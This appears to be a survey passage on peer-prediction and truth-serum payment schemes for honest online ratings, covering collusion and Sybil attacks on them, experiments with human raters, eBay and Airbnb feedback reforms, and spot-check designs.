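Schemes that compare ratings of different items make constant praise unprofitable, but a ring can still profit from a secret code, such as praising every seller whose name is in the first half of the alphabet and criticizing the rest. As in the earlier example with used goods, two members paired with each other earn 0.5 under the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, compared with 0.08 for honesty. A member paired with an honest rater earns zero on average, so the code earns more than honesty once a member's chance of being paired with another member exceeds 16%.

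### Drawing the reference rater late

Colluders gain most when the center scores them against each other. Miller and colleagues were unsure whether two colluding raters could profit overall, because one gains by knowing what the other will report, but the other may lose when scored against an honest rater. In the seller example, the gain is much larger than the loss. If both always report "satisfied," the one scored against the other averages −0.340, compared with −0.632 for honest reporting. The other, scored against an honest rater, drops only to −0.656. Together they gain about 0.27, or 19 dollars at a scale of 73.

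Miller and colleagues suggest that the center draw reference raters at random after all the reports are in. Two friends among 100 raters would then have about a 1% chance of being matched, and they would lose money by always praising. Members of larger groups are matched with each other more often. Once a member's chance of being matched with another exceeds about 8%, accounts that always praise earn more in total than honest accounts. Below about 20%, a dissatisfied member would still earn more by telling the truth, so collusion among independent people should fail. One party controlling several Sybil accounts can keep praising from all of them, because there are no separate members to defect.

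The random draw costs the center no money, but the center has to keep reports secret until it has collected enough of them, so later buyers wait longer for information. The center also needs many raters for each seller.

### Which groups can payments deter?

Jurca and Faltings discourage raters from lying as a group by adding conditions to the linear program that sets the payments. With four raters, the center can pay a rater when exactly two of the other three agree with the report, and pay nothing when all three do. In the seller example, paying 33 dollars for a complaint and 18 dollars for praise under this rule offsets a 5-dollar gain from hiding a bad trade. Honest raters earn 7.69 dollars on average, compared with 7 dollars under the cheapest payments that use one reference rater. If all four raters give praise, the center pays them nothing. It can also add a few cents for a rater who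 disagrees with the other three when they are unanimous, so that everyone always giving praise is no longer an equilibrium.

Stronger guarantees can cost far more. This happens in a version of their plumber example where bad plumbers satisfy 15% of customers instead of 20%. All the payments below make lying cost a rater at least 1 dollar on average.

| Who may collude | Do they share gains? | What the center can guarantee | Largest payment, in dollars |
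|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one reference rater) | – | Honesty is an equilibrium | 2.62 |
| All 4 raters, using the same strategy | No | No dishonest equilibrium pays more than honesty | 4.52 |
| All 4 raters, using the same strategy | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium | 12.37 |
| 2 of 4 raters | No | Honesty is best whatever the other colluder reports | 3.58 |
| One party with 3 of 6 accounts | Yes | The party reports the right number of good trades | 45.54 |
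| One party with 5 of 6 accounts | Yes | The party reports the right number of good trades | 5,569 |
| All raters | Yes | Nothing | – |

The guarantees against collusion among all raters have gaps. Jurca and Faltings leave out randomized strategies because they think people are unlikely to use anything so complicated. Yet in the seller example, raters who ignore their trades and report "satisfied" with 65% probability earn 7.98 dollars, slightly more than honest raters. The scheme in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* covers randomized strategies too, provided that raters can only agree on an equilibrium beforehand and can't share money.

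Raters can also take different roles. If three always complain and one always praises, the three earn 33 dollars each and the fourth earns a few cents. Jurca and Faltings prove that some dishonest equilibrium always remains when all raters can assign roles before trading. But the center can set payments so that at least one member earns less than under honesty and so has a reason to refuse.

Guarantees against smaller groups depend on the other raters being honest. If more than half of the raters collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice *whatever* the other colluders report, because the colluders have enough reports to offset any pattern of honest ones. Such payments usually exist when no more than half collude. Jurca and Faltings found them for the largest possible group in more than 95% of 5,000 randomly generated settings. Protection against groups of up to a third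 of the raters costs almost nothing extra, but the cost rises exponentially beyond that. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, an earlier version of this work, therefore suggests a third as the practical limit.

Jurca and Faltings (2009) claim that when the center pays for agreement with exactly two of the other three raters, a single honest outsider leaves honesty as the only equilibrium for the rest. This claim is too strong, as the seller example shows. If three raters always complain, each earns 33 dollars whenever the honest outsider was satisfied, or about 21 dollars on average. A colluding rater who switched to praise would earn a few cents at most. A center that expects only some raters to collude needs payments designed for that case.

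### Colluders who share their gains

If all raters collude and split what they earn, no payments can keep them honest. The total payment depends only on the reports, so the group submits whichever reports pay most, regardless of how the trades went. Under the payments of 33 and 18 dollars, the group would have three members complain and one give praise, and each would receive 24.75 dollars after splitting the total.

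Miller and colleagues point out that a balanced budget removes this profit. But then lying costs the group nothing either, so even a tiny bribe from outside would be enough to make its members lie.

Raters who share information after trading are a problem even if they don't share money. Once a rater knows all the other reports, "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" each earn a fixed payment. The better-paid report is the same whether the rater's own trade went well or badly, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly better in both cases. *It Takes Two* (2024), a paper on paying people to verify blockchain transactions, separates colluders who only share money from those who also share their observations. It describes several difficulties in designing payments that resist the second group.

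Jurca and Faltings prove that if one outsider reports honestly, the center can obtain correct information even from a party that controls *all* the other accounts. The center sets the payments so that these accounts together earn a proper score for forecasting the outsider's report. It derives the forecast from the number of "satisfied" reports they submit, so the party does best by submitting the true number. Individual accounts may still submit false reports, as long as the total is right.

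Payments can reach the $5,569 in the table because, after five trades, changing the result of one trade barely changes the forecast for a sixth. The proof also assumes that every account has really traded, that the center knows how many accounts the party controls, and that the outsider is honest regardless of pay. A real marketplace is unlikely to meet these conditions, so in practice a majority that shares its gains can defeat the scheme.

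### Raters who want to do damage

Some attackers don't care what the center pays them. In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) assume that a fraction of raters may pool everything they have seen and report whatever they like. The aim is to keep the other raters honest, since they do respond to payments.

One simple scheme pays a rater according to how much the rater's reports on many items reveal about the reports of one other randomly chosen rater. If a share $\alpha$ of the raters is adversarial, the proof limits the gain from lying to about $4\alpha$, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of items grows. In the seller example, honesty earns only 0.08 on this measure, so the proof guarantees nothing once 2% of the raters are adversarial. Honest reporting may survive larger attacks, but the proof doesn't show that it will.

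A more elaborate scheme pairs each rater with every other rater on separate batches of items. Adversaries then control only a few of the batches, and a learning algorithm can estimate how the remaining raters' reports are related despite the corrupted reports. The amount a rater could gain by lying approaches zero as the numbers of raters and items grow.

The proof requires that fewer than 1 in 900 raters be adversarial, though a better learning algorithm would raise that limit. It also assumes that every pair of raters is related in the same way and that the self-interested raters all use the same strategy. The center needs at least as many items as a rater has peers, unless it pays only a random subset of the raters. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave open how to detect and punish the adversaries.

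### Costlier accounts and the search for rings

A center can also make accounts expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit or accepting ratings only after a purchase. With 100 real raters, an attacker needs 25 fake accounts to control a fifth of all accounts. With three real raters, one fake account is enough, so this defense does little for new sellers. Honest raters also have to pay, while a seller who buys from their own shop gets most of the money back.

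An account should also cost more than it can earn. With logarithmic payments that offset a 5-dollar temptation, a rater who praises every seller without buying anything earns about 43 dollars per rating, even if everyone else is honest. Paying in points that users can't transfer makes extra accounts less attractive. Jurca and Faltings note that on Slashdot, ten accounts with bad karma (the site's reputation points) are worth less than one with good karma.

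Statistical checks can look for accounts that agree too often, but among many raters, some honest pairs will also agree often by chance. In the seller example, two honest raters agree about a seller 62.5% of the time, so they agree on 20 sellers in a row about once in 12,000 cases. But 1,000 raters form almost 500,000 pairs. If every pair had rated 20 sellers in common, about 41 honest pairs would agree on all of them. Colluding accounts could also escape notice by disagreeing now and then.

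Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that the center hire an outside expert to evaluate the product when it sees suspicious patterns. They compare this to a university provost who normally accepts departments' promotion recommendations but examines the candidates directly when a department's pattern looks suspicious.

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study a crowd in which an unknown group of raters is reliable and the rest may be adversarial. They prove that a manager who evaluates a few items personally can select almost all the good items and few bad ones. The work required of the manager and each rater doesn't grow with the size of the crowd.

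## Do people rate more honestly under these schemes?

In several experiments, people lied less after researchers told them that a truth serum would reward honest answers. But two recent studies with more than 700 participants each found no gain in honesty. In the main experiment on peer prediction, people lied far more under the scheme than when they received flat pay.

In some of these studies, researchers can measure lying because they know the truth, or at least what honest answers would look like in aggregate. In others, they ask about attitudes or private conduct and can only show that the answers changed. They usually treat a shift toward more embarrassing answers as a sign of greater honesty, which is a plausible assumption.

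### Claiming to know things that don't exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items they recognized on a long list of names and terms. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment (133 people), the truth-serum group learned that a scoring method published in *Science* rewards honesty, and that the top third of scorers would win $25. In the comparison group, a random third won $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie. In the second experiment (117 people), the truth serum set the payment for each item, people saw that payment straight away, and the reward for claiming an item was 25 cents. These are the shares of items that people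 said they recognized:

| Incentive | Invented items, first experiment | Invented items, second experiment | Real items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Reward for claiming | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Both | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the temptation to lie, and people still said they knew the real items. But it also offered more money than lying did. In the first experiment, claiming to know every item would have earned a typical person about $4.17 more, while the truth serum offered a one-in-three chance of $25, which is worth $8.33 on average.

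Some of the remaining false claims were probably honest mistakes. Under the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment still claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction," presumably because they mistook it for "interjection."

The scores mostly worked as Prelec's theory predicts. In the first experiment's truth-serum group, claiming an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it scored +0.34. In the second, false claims lost points even when the center had only about ten earlier responses to compare them with, which is encouraging for sellers with few ratings. But Weaver and Prelec also computed scores for people who earned 10 cents per claim and had been asked to answer honestly, but had heard nothing about the truth serum. Lying was common in that group, and the formula would have rewarded it, giving +0.23 for claiming an invented item and +0.08 for denying it.

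A later experiment compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Everyone also earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. People who had signed the oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while people under the truth serum claimed to know 21%.

Weaver and Prelec also tested the method on a vote over whether every member of the group should donate $4 to an arts agency. The donation won 44% support when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but scored by the truth serum. The binding vote is a good stand-in for the truth, though with 114 people in four groups the estimates are rough.

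An earlier study by Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect with students. On average over two votes, 40% voted in favor when the donation was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% under the truth serum, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 schemes (Lehmann, 2024). Warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous worked just as well as the truth serum.

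### Coins and dice

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test. The researchers asked 3,854 online workers to flip a coin five times in private and report the results, and paid them one cent for each head they reported. Nobody could tell whether a particular worker had lied, but honest reports would have been about 50% tails overall.

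The comparison group reported 43% tails. The truth serum group reported 47% after hearing that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would earn 50 cents. If half the flips were tails and the only lies were tails reported as heads, people misreported about 14% of their tails in the comparison group and 6% in the truth serum group.

In a second test, people reported five rolls of a die and earned one cent per point. The test had three groups of about a thousand people: a comparison group, a group told about the scoring, and a group that was also shown the current score beside each option. Frank and colleagues used a chi-square statistic to measure how far the reported rolls differed from those of a fair die. It would average about 5 if everyone were honest, but was 387 in the comparison group, 148 in the group only told about the scoring, and 101 in the group also shown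 the scores. Lying fell a good deal in both truth-serum groups but remained common.

The stakes in both tests were tiny. Falsely reporting five heads earned 5 cents, while a one-in-three chance of the 50-cent bonus was worth about 17 cents. We can't tell from these results whether the method would keep raters honest if a seller offered them a refund for a five-star rating.

### Peer prediction with real players

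Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled experiment on how people play a peer-prediction game. They told online workers a Halloween story in which a group of children visits one of two houses, with equal odds. Both houses give out M&M's and gummy bears, but one gives M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%. Each child privately gets one candy from that house, then tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child according to what the others claimed.

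The candy stands for the signal and the clown for the center. The computer dealt the candies, so the researchers knew every player's true signal. The same three or four players played together for 20 or 30 rounds and couldn't talk to each other. They saw the full payment table and a summary of earlier claims. The researchers ran more than 100 games with each version of the payments.

The first version scored each player against one other player. Each player earned an average of $0.91 per round if everyone was honest, but $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. The share of games in which all three players always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. About 5% of games ended with everyone honest.

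This fits the tipping points described earlier. With these payments, a player who got gummy bears can expect to earn more by claiming M&M's once about 21% of the possible reference raters always claim M&M's, even if the rest are honest. A third of the players claimed M&M's in every round.

Gao and colleagues then tried to make uniform answers less attractive. Paying $1.50 for agreement on either candy didn't help, because players settled on gummy bears, the more common candy, in 36% of games. They next tried four-player payments like those Jurca and Faltings had designed to prevent collusion, which pay most when exactly two of the other three agree. In one version, a uniform answer paid $0.15 per round, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Fewer than 2% of games ended in a uniform answer, but none ended with everyone honest, and only 16% of players were honest throughout.

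A separate group of 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had nothing to gain by it.

This result is a serious challenge to peer prediction, because Miller and colleagues had expected people to settle on honesty as the natural thing to do, and these players did not. But the experiment made flat pay look better than it would in a marketplace. Someone who gets a candy and a fixed fee has no reason to lie and no work to avoid, while a buyer in a marketplace may want to be kind, fear a bad rating in return or not bother to open the parcel. The instructions also presented a false claim as perfectly acceptable, and people on flat pay never saw anyone else's claims. The experiment shows that people will find a lie that pays better than honesty when they can see the payments and play repeatedly with the same partners. Such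 a lie would be harder to find in a marketplace that draws reference raters at random from a large crowd.

Schemes that pay more for matching on rare answers have done somewhat better. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Jurca and colleagues, 2014) tested the Peer Truth Serum on tasks where online workers tend to make the same mistake, and found that the bonus reduced the bias. Lehmann describes two further trials, one on students grading each other's work in a real class and one on online workers reporting about themselves. Both found small but statistically significant improvements in data quality. The researchers in both trials explained only the scheme's basic features, and it is unclear how well participants understood them.

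Paying people to match others' answers also works when those others have their own reason to be accurate. In a trial by Karger and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Some earned a flat fee, some were paid for matching the real outcome, and some were paid for matching the forecasts of a separate team of proven forecasters. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the flat-fee group. The expert team was itself paid for accuracy, so participants could not gain by settling on an uninformative answer.

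### Ratings that decide who gets money

The field study closest to a reputation system is *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022). The researchers asked owners of very small businesses in India to rank their neighbors' businesses on measures including how much each would gain from extra capital. They then gave cash grants to randomly chosen owners so they could check the rankings against what happened to profits.

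Neighbors could identify owners who would earn high returns on extra capital. The average return was 9.4% a month, but the estimate for owners ranked in the top third by their peers was between 24% and 30%. When people believed that their rankings would influence who got a grant, however, they skewed them in favor of family and friends. Paying for truthful answers with a peer-prediction rule made the rankings more accurate again.

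These raters knew the people they rated, had a real motive to lie and were reporting on something that mattered to them. Almost none of the online experiments had raters like this. But these raters were also neighbors who would see each other again, so the payments may work differently on a large website, where buyers are strangers.

### Answers that nobody can check

*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about practices such as looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers paid the truth-serum bonuses to charity. Psychologists who heard that the scoring rewarded truthful answers admitted to somewhat more of these practices, and the increase was larger for practices they considered harder to defend.

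One would expect that pattern if people had been hiding the worst things, but nobody knows what the psychologists really did. Respondents also estimated what share of guilty colleagues would admit it. Lehmann points out that this question allows that some would lie, but the method makes honesty the best answer only if everyone else is honest.

The extra question does give another way to estimate the true rate. Van de Schoot and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia*, asked PhD candidates about gift authorship (naming someone as an author who did not earn it). In one sample, 31% admitted to it, and respondents guessed that only 42% of those who had done it would say so. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of about 73%. Respondents also guessed directly that 40% of their colleagues had done it, and with estimates this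 far apart, such surveys can settle little without a check.

Other studies of this kind have had mixed results. In Lehmann's review, people who heard about the truth serum reported a greater willingness to commit offenses, but gave the same answers as a flat-fee group about their health, well-being and language skills. They were slightly less likely to accept an answer the researchers had preselected, which may mean they paid more attention.

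The two most careful studies are registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger in which the truth serum had changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, such as whether torture is ever permissible. They tested 706 people in four groups and found no significant change on any of the seven questions, though one narrowly missed the threshold (a p-value of 0.007006, where the limit was 0.007). They count the result as a failed replication but could not rule out small effects.

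Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how much they agreed with ten statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. The researchers predicted that the truth serum would raise agreement, but agreement was clearly lower under it. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 23.1 under the truth serum and 25.0 in the comparison group.

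Neville and Williams suggest that people who expected a check on their answers may have tried harder to look good. They may instead have thought more carefully and rejected a few prejudices they would otherwise have agreed with out of habit. The data can't show which explanation is right. This is also a reason for caution about the psychologists' survey. If more embarrassing answers can count as honesty in one study and less embarrassing ones in another, a shift in either direction is weak evidence that people became more honest. The tests with invented names, coins and dice deserve more weight than the studies of embarrassing answers, even though their subject matter is further from real ratings.

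### Does the payment or the promise do the work?

In most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum, participants never see the scoring formula. Researchers tell them that honest answers earn more, and they can't check whether this is true. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most of the supposed evidence for the truth serum shows the effect of the announcement rather than of the scoring.

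The coin test supports him. A fair coin's result gives no information about how other people's coins landed, so stochastic relevance fails and no payment based on other people's reports can reward the truth. Participants also never saw a score while answering. They lied less because they believed an algorithm could detect lies, and presumably would have done so even if the researchers had picked the winners at random. Frank and colleagues accept that the mere threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the result when people don't see their scores.

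In the dice test, the truth-serum group that saw its scores did not report significantly different rolls from the truth-serum group that didn't. Seeing the scores made more difference when people chose their own fee, from 10 cents to a dollar, for a short quiz. Fewer people asked for the full dollar and more asked for 80 cents, but there is no true fee to compare these answers with, so the change doesn't show whether people were more honest.

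The best evidence that payments matter by themselves comes from a small experiment by Weaver and Prelec. They gave 27 people the list of real and invented items, said nothing about honesty, and showed the payment after each answer. At first these people claimed invented items about as often as people on flat pay. By the last quarter of the list, they claimed fewer than either the flat-pay group or the group that had heard about the truth serum, though only the difference from the flat-pay group was statistically significant. They had learned from the payments that false claims cost them money. But the payments were based on the answers of an earlier group that had been promised a reward for honesty, so the payments already favored the truth. The experiment doesn't show that payments alone would make a group honest if nobody had been promised such a reward.

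A related scheme, the Bayesian market, offers cleaner evidence on effort. Participants bet on whether the share of people who answer "yes" will be above or below a stated price. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a version in which people guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the real one. Before guessing, they could do some tedious work to draw a marble from the real box. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. According to Lehmann, people in the market did more of the work than people on flat pay, but less than people who were paid for the right answer.

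Higher pay alone does not seem to make people much more honest. Frank and colleagues raised the comparison group's pay to match what the truth-serum groups could expect, and honesty did not improve. Schoenegger and Verheyen found that a bonus for "quality" changed none of the seven answers compared with ordinary pay. Asking people to predict others' answers changed one of the seven, so a small part of any truth-serum effect may come from the extra question.

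Proving that the bonus was real did not help either. Neville and Williams split their survey into two parts and paid one group its first bonuses in between, expecting this to build trust. The group's answers were no different from those of people who were paid only at the end.

Explaining the payments in more detail can lead to more false reports. The players in the Halloween game knew exactly what each combination of claims would pay, and used this to find a strategy that paid more than honesty. People can also misreport because they misunderstand the payments, even when there is nobody to coordinate with. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a proper scoring rule that pays in lottery tickets, the method mentioned earlier for raters who dislike risk. People given detailed information about the incentives made more false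 reports than those who weren't, and tended to shift their answers toward the middle of the scale. When people chose directly among the payments, without a forecasting question, most failed to pick the one that is best in theory.

Some of these errors follow a pattern that a center could correct. *Lossed in translation* attributes distorted reports under the quadratic rule to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In an experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam, adjusting the rule for loss aversion brought the students' reports closer to their true beliefs.

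These experiments suggest telling raters that honest answers score higher, without explaining the formula, as Prelec also recommended. But that may be false. Under the truth serum, honest answers score higher only if the other raters are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, and a center can't guarantee either. In Lehmann's example from a survey of energy experts, forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% received a high score, as did forecasts of a rise of more than 50%. Forecasts in between received a negative score, so an expert who honestly expected a 40% rise lost points for saying so.

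People who take one survey are unlikely to notice such things, but buyers who rate sellers every week and see what they earn each time may well notice, and may then stop believing the promise that made them honest.

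## When do spot checks or changes to the rating procedure work better?

A center can remove some motives for misreporting without a scoring formula by changing when ratings appear or who may give them. The clearest example of such a motive is fear of retaliation. Buyers can criticize a seller safely if the seller can't see the criticism before rating them, or can't give them a bad rating.

### Taking away the chance to retaliate

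Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, tested two such changes for eBay with 192 students in Cologne. The students played 60 rounds of a trading game in which the winning bidder paid first and the seller then chose what quality to deliver. In the first version, buyers and sellers rated each other openly, as on eBay at the time. In the second, neither saw the other's rating before giving their own. The third kept the open ratings but let buyers add a separate quality score, which sellers did not see before rating the buyer.

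| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus buyers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that buyers rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Trades that sellers rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gain in efficiency over open ratings | – | 16% (not significant) | 27% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a feedback score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |

eBay introduced the buyers' score in 2007, and some buyers used it for criticism that they kept out of their public rating. Among buyers who gave sellers the lowest detailed scores, about 15% still praised them publicly. Sellers gave these buyers a negative rating in return 0.4% of the time, compared with 46.8% when the public rating was negative too.

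In May 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the quality of the marketplace improved. They attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers providing better service. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, also found that buyers were more satisfied after a reform that made ratings less biased, but they found no increase in the rate at which sellers left. Under the 2008 rule, sellers can no longer warn each other about buyers who don't pay or who blackmail them with the threat of a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues heard of both problems from traders, but thought seller misconduct was more serious.

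Airbnb kept ratings in both directions and changed the timing. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2018), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared users whose reviews appeared immediately with users whose reviews stayed hidden until both guest and host had submitted one. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Airbnb also revealed a hidden review once two weeks had passed since checkout. Hiding reviews reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. It also increased the number of reviews, partly because people wanted to read what the other side had written. But the researchers found no effect on market outcomes, even with large samples, as Fradkin reports in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*

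RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, made a similar change in 2005. Bolton and colleagues found that the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly and programmers received fewer ratings. Hiding ratings therefore seems to reduce retaliation reliably, but there is less evidence that it helps later buyers. Dishonest sellers can delay a bad rating until the deadline by not rating the buyer. Hiding ratings also doesn't stop raters from inflating scores out of kindness, which seems to have happened on the labor platform that Filippas and colleagues studied, even though it had a similar rule.

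When people don't leave reviews at all, a different remedy is needed. In another Airbnb experiment, described in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) offered guests a coupon for reviewing places that had no reviews yet. Guests wrote more reviews, and more negative ones, but the quality of later stays did not improve. Fradkin attributes this to the extra reviews being less closely related to quality than the ones people wrote unprompted.

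### Checking a share of the ratings

Kindness, bribes and laziness can distort ratings even when nobody can retaliate. To counter them, the center can verify a random share $p$ of the ratings and charge a fine $F$ for each one that fails. If a check always reveals what the buyer experienced, a lie that gains $\Delta$ costs $pF$ on average, so honesty pays if

$$p > \frac{\Delta}{F}.$$

With a 5-dollar gain from lying and a 50-dollar fine, the center has to check just over 10% of ratings.

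Real checks make mistakes. If a false report fails with probability $c$ and an honest one with probability $e$, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{\Delta}{(c-e)F}.$$

If checks are right 90% of the time, the required checking rate rises to 12.5%, and honest buyers lose about 63 cents per rating to undeserved fines.

The check also has to cover the same trade that the buyer rated. If the center sends a trusted shopper to make a separate purchase from the same seller, a fine for disagreeing with the shopper would favor false praise over an honest complaint, just as plain agreement payments do. The center could use the shopper as the reference rater in a peer-prediction scheme, but if it did this for only 10% of ratings, the prizes for agreeing on satisfaction and on dissatisfaction would have to total about 280 dollars, instead of the 28 dollars needed when it scores every rating.

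Spot checks can also encourage effort. Buyers who report "satisfied" without opening the parcel fail a perfect check 35% of the time. If looking takes a dollar's worth of time and the fine is 50 dollars, the center has to check about 6% of ratings to make looking worthwhile.

Under this scheme, no buyer's payment depends on what other buyers report, so there is no tipping point and a ring gains nothing by coordinating its answers. The main limitation is the size of the fine. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that a few checks are enough if the penalties are harsh enough, but that in most real applications the center can't pay people less than zero. If a center pays 3 dollars per rating and can only withhold that payment, it can't outweigh a 5-dollar gain from lying, even if it checks every rating. It needs a deposit from raters or a larger reward for passing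 a check.

### Does peer prediction reduce the number of checks?

Using peer prediction for the ratings that aren't spot-checked can require *more* checks than paying everyone a flat amount for those ratings. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

In the seller example, suppose looking costs a buyer 1 dollar and the center pays 10 dollars for a rating that passes a perfect check. Buyers who report "satisfied" without looking pass 65% of the time, so looking earns 3.50 dollars more per check. If unchecked ratings get flat pay, the center has to check $1/3.5$ of ratings, or 29%, to cover the cost of looking.

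Now suppose that the center pays 2 dollars whenever an unchecked rating matches another buyer's. If everyone else always reports "satisfied," a buyer who does the same always gets the 2 dollars, while one who looks and reports honestly gets it only 65% of the time. The checks now have to make up for this 70-cent loss as well as the effort:

$$3.5\,p - 0.7\,(1-p) > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 0.405.$$

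The required rate has risen from 29% to just over 40%.

Some peer prediction schemes have a lazy equilibrium that would pay more than honesty if examining items took no effort and nobody checked the ratings. Gao and colleagues prove that adding such a scheme to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed to eliminate the lazy equilibrium or make it pay less than honesty. When the center pays for simple agreement, raters can create this equilibrium by always giving praise. When the scheme compares different items, they need a signal they can all read without effort, such as an essay's length. Gao and colleagues show that, with such a signal, the result covers Correlated Agreement and, under the usual symmetric scoring rules, the robust versions of the truth serum. They had also used spot checks with flat pay to grade students' work in a large class over three years, and report that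 it worked well.

The proof makes several assumptions that favor spot checks:

- The reward for passing a check is fixed, so the center can't make up for fewer checks with larger rewards.
- Only the number of checks matters, and payments are free. This suits grades or website points better than money.
- All raters see exactly the same cheap signal, and it is unrelated to quality. A later version, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), allows some relation to quality.

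Peer prediction can make honesty an equilibrium without any checks, which may be enough if most raters are already honest. The result concerns a more demanding goal, and checks are needed to meet it. The goal is to make sure that raters don't earn more when they are all lazy than when they are all honest.

Gao and colleagues describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that avoids the problem by arranging graders in layers. Teaching assistants check only the top layer, and the center scores each lower layer against the one above. Graders in the top layer do best by being honest, so those in each layer below do too, and honesty is the only equilibrium. But graders have to know which layer they are in, and the center has to treat graders in different layers differently.

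Xu and colleagues object that the proof assumes much of its conclusion. If looking is free, even a tiny rate of spot checks makes honesty worthwhile. The proof requires that the lazy equilibrium pay more than honesty even when looking is free, so it considers only schemes that can't replace any spot checks. Xu and colleagues propose measuring a scheme's "spot check equivalence," the share of ratings that the center would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. A value of 1 means that the scheme does as well as checking every rating, and 0 means that it does no better than paying at random.

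One simulation had 50 raters each label 50 items with one of four answers, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing task. Each rater earned a payment for every rater they outscored. At a moderate level of effort, simple agreement payments and the Peer Truth Serum did better than checking 60% of the items, while Correlated Agreement did about as well as checking slightly less than 50%. All the schemes did worse when raters made little effort, because each rater's score then depended on careless reports from the others.

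These figures are encouraging, but the simulation assumes that raters report whatever they see. Simple agreement did well under that assumption, but real raters could earn more from it by always giving the same answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings have signals that take little effort to get, and that the criticism may be strong there. Their result supports peer scoring for a center that worries mainly about careless raters, but a center that worries about coordinated false praise should give more weight to Gao and colleagues.

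### What one rater's score can tell the center

A scheme that rewards honesty on average can still give an honest rater a bad score. Suppose all buyers are honest except one, who praises every seller without looking, and the center wants to identify that buyer with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. Under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule, an honest buyer averages only 0.024 more than the lazy buyer, and single scores vary so much that the center would need about 2,700 ratings from a buyer to tell which kind they are. With the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, which compares ratings of different sellers, it would need about 800. Seven perfect spot checks would be enough, because an honest buyer never fails one and the lazy buyer passes all seven only 5% of the time.

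Luck averages out over many ratings, so this matters less for payments than for decisions to exclude someone. Suppose a tenth of raters are lazy in this way, and the center uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme to exclude anyone with a low average after 20 ratings. A threshold that excludes a tenth of the honest raters would catch only about a fifth of the lazy ones, so roughly four out of five excluded raters would be honest.

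*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2021) studies this problem in peer grading, where students might receive a grade for how well they grade others. It points out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a guaranteed B. A scheme has high measurement integrity if its scores reliably reflect the quality of each rater's reports. The paper tests schemes for this property in simulated classes of 500 students and with real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course.

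Most peer-prediction schemes did worse than a simple baseline that scored students by how far the grades they gave were from the average of all grades given to the same work. In the simulations, the baseline's scores tracked accuracy almost perfectly after enough assignments. But students could easily game it by moving the grades they gave toward the expected class average. The best compromise combined peer prediction with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. One such version was among the most accurate, and in the simulations students gained essentially nothing from any dishonest strategy the researchers tried.

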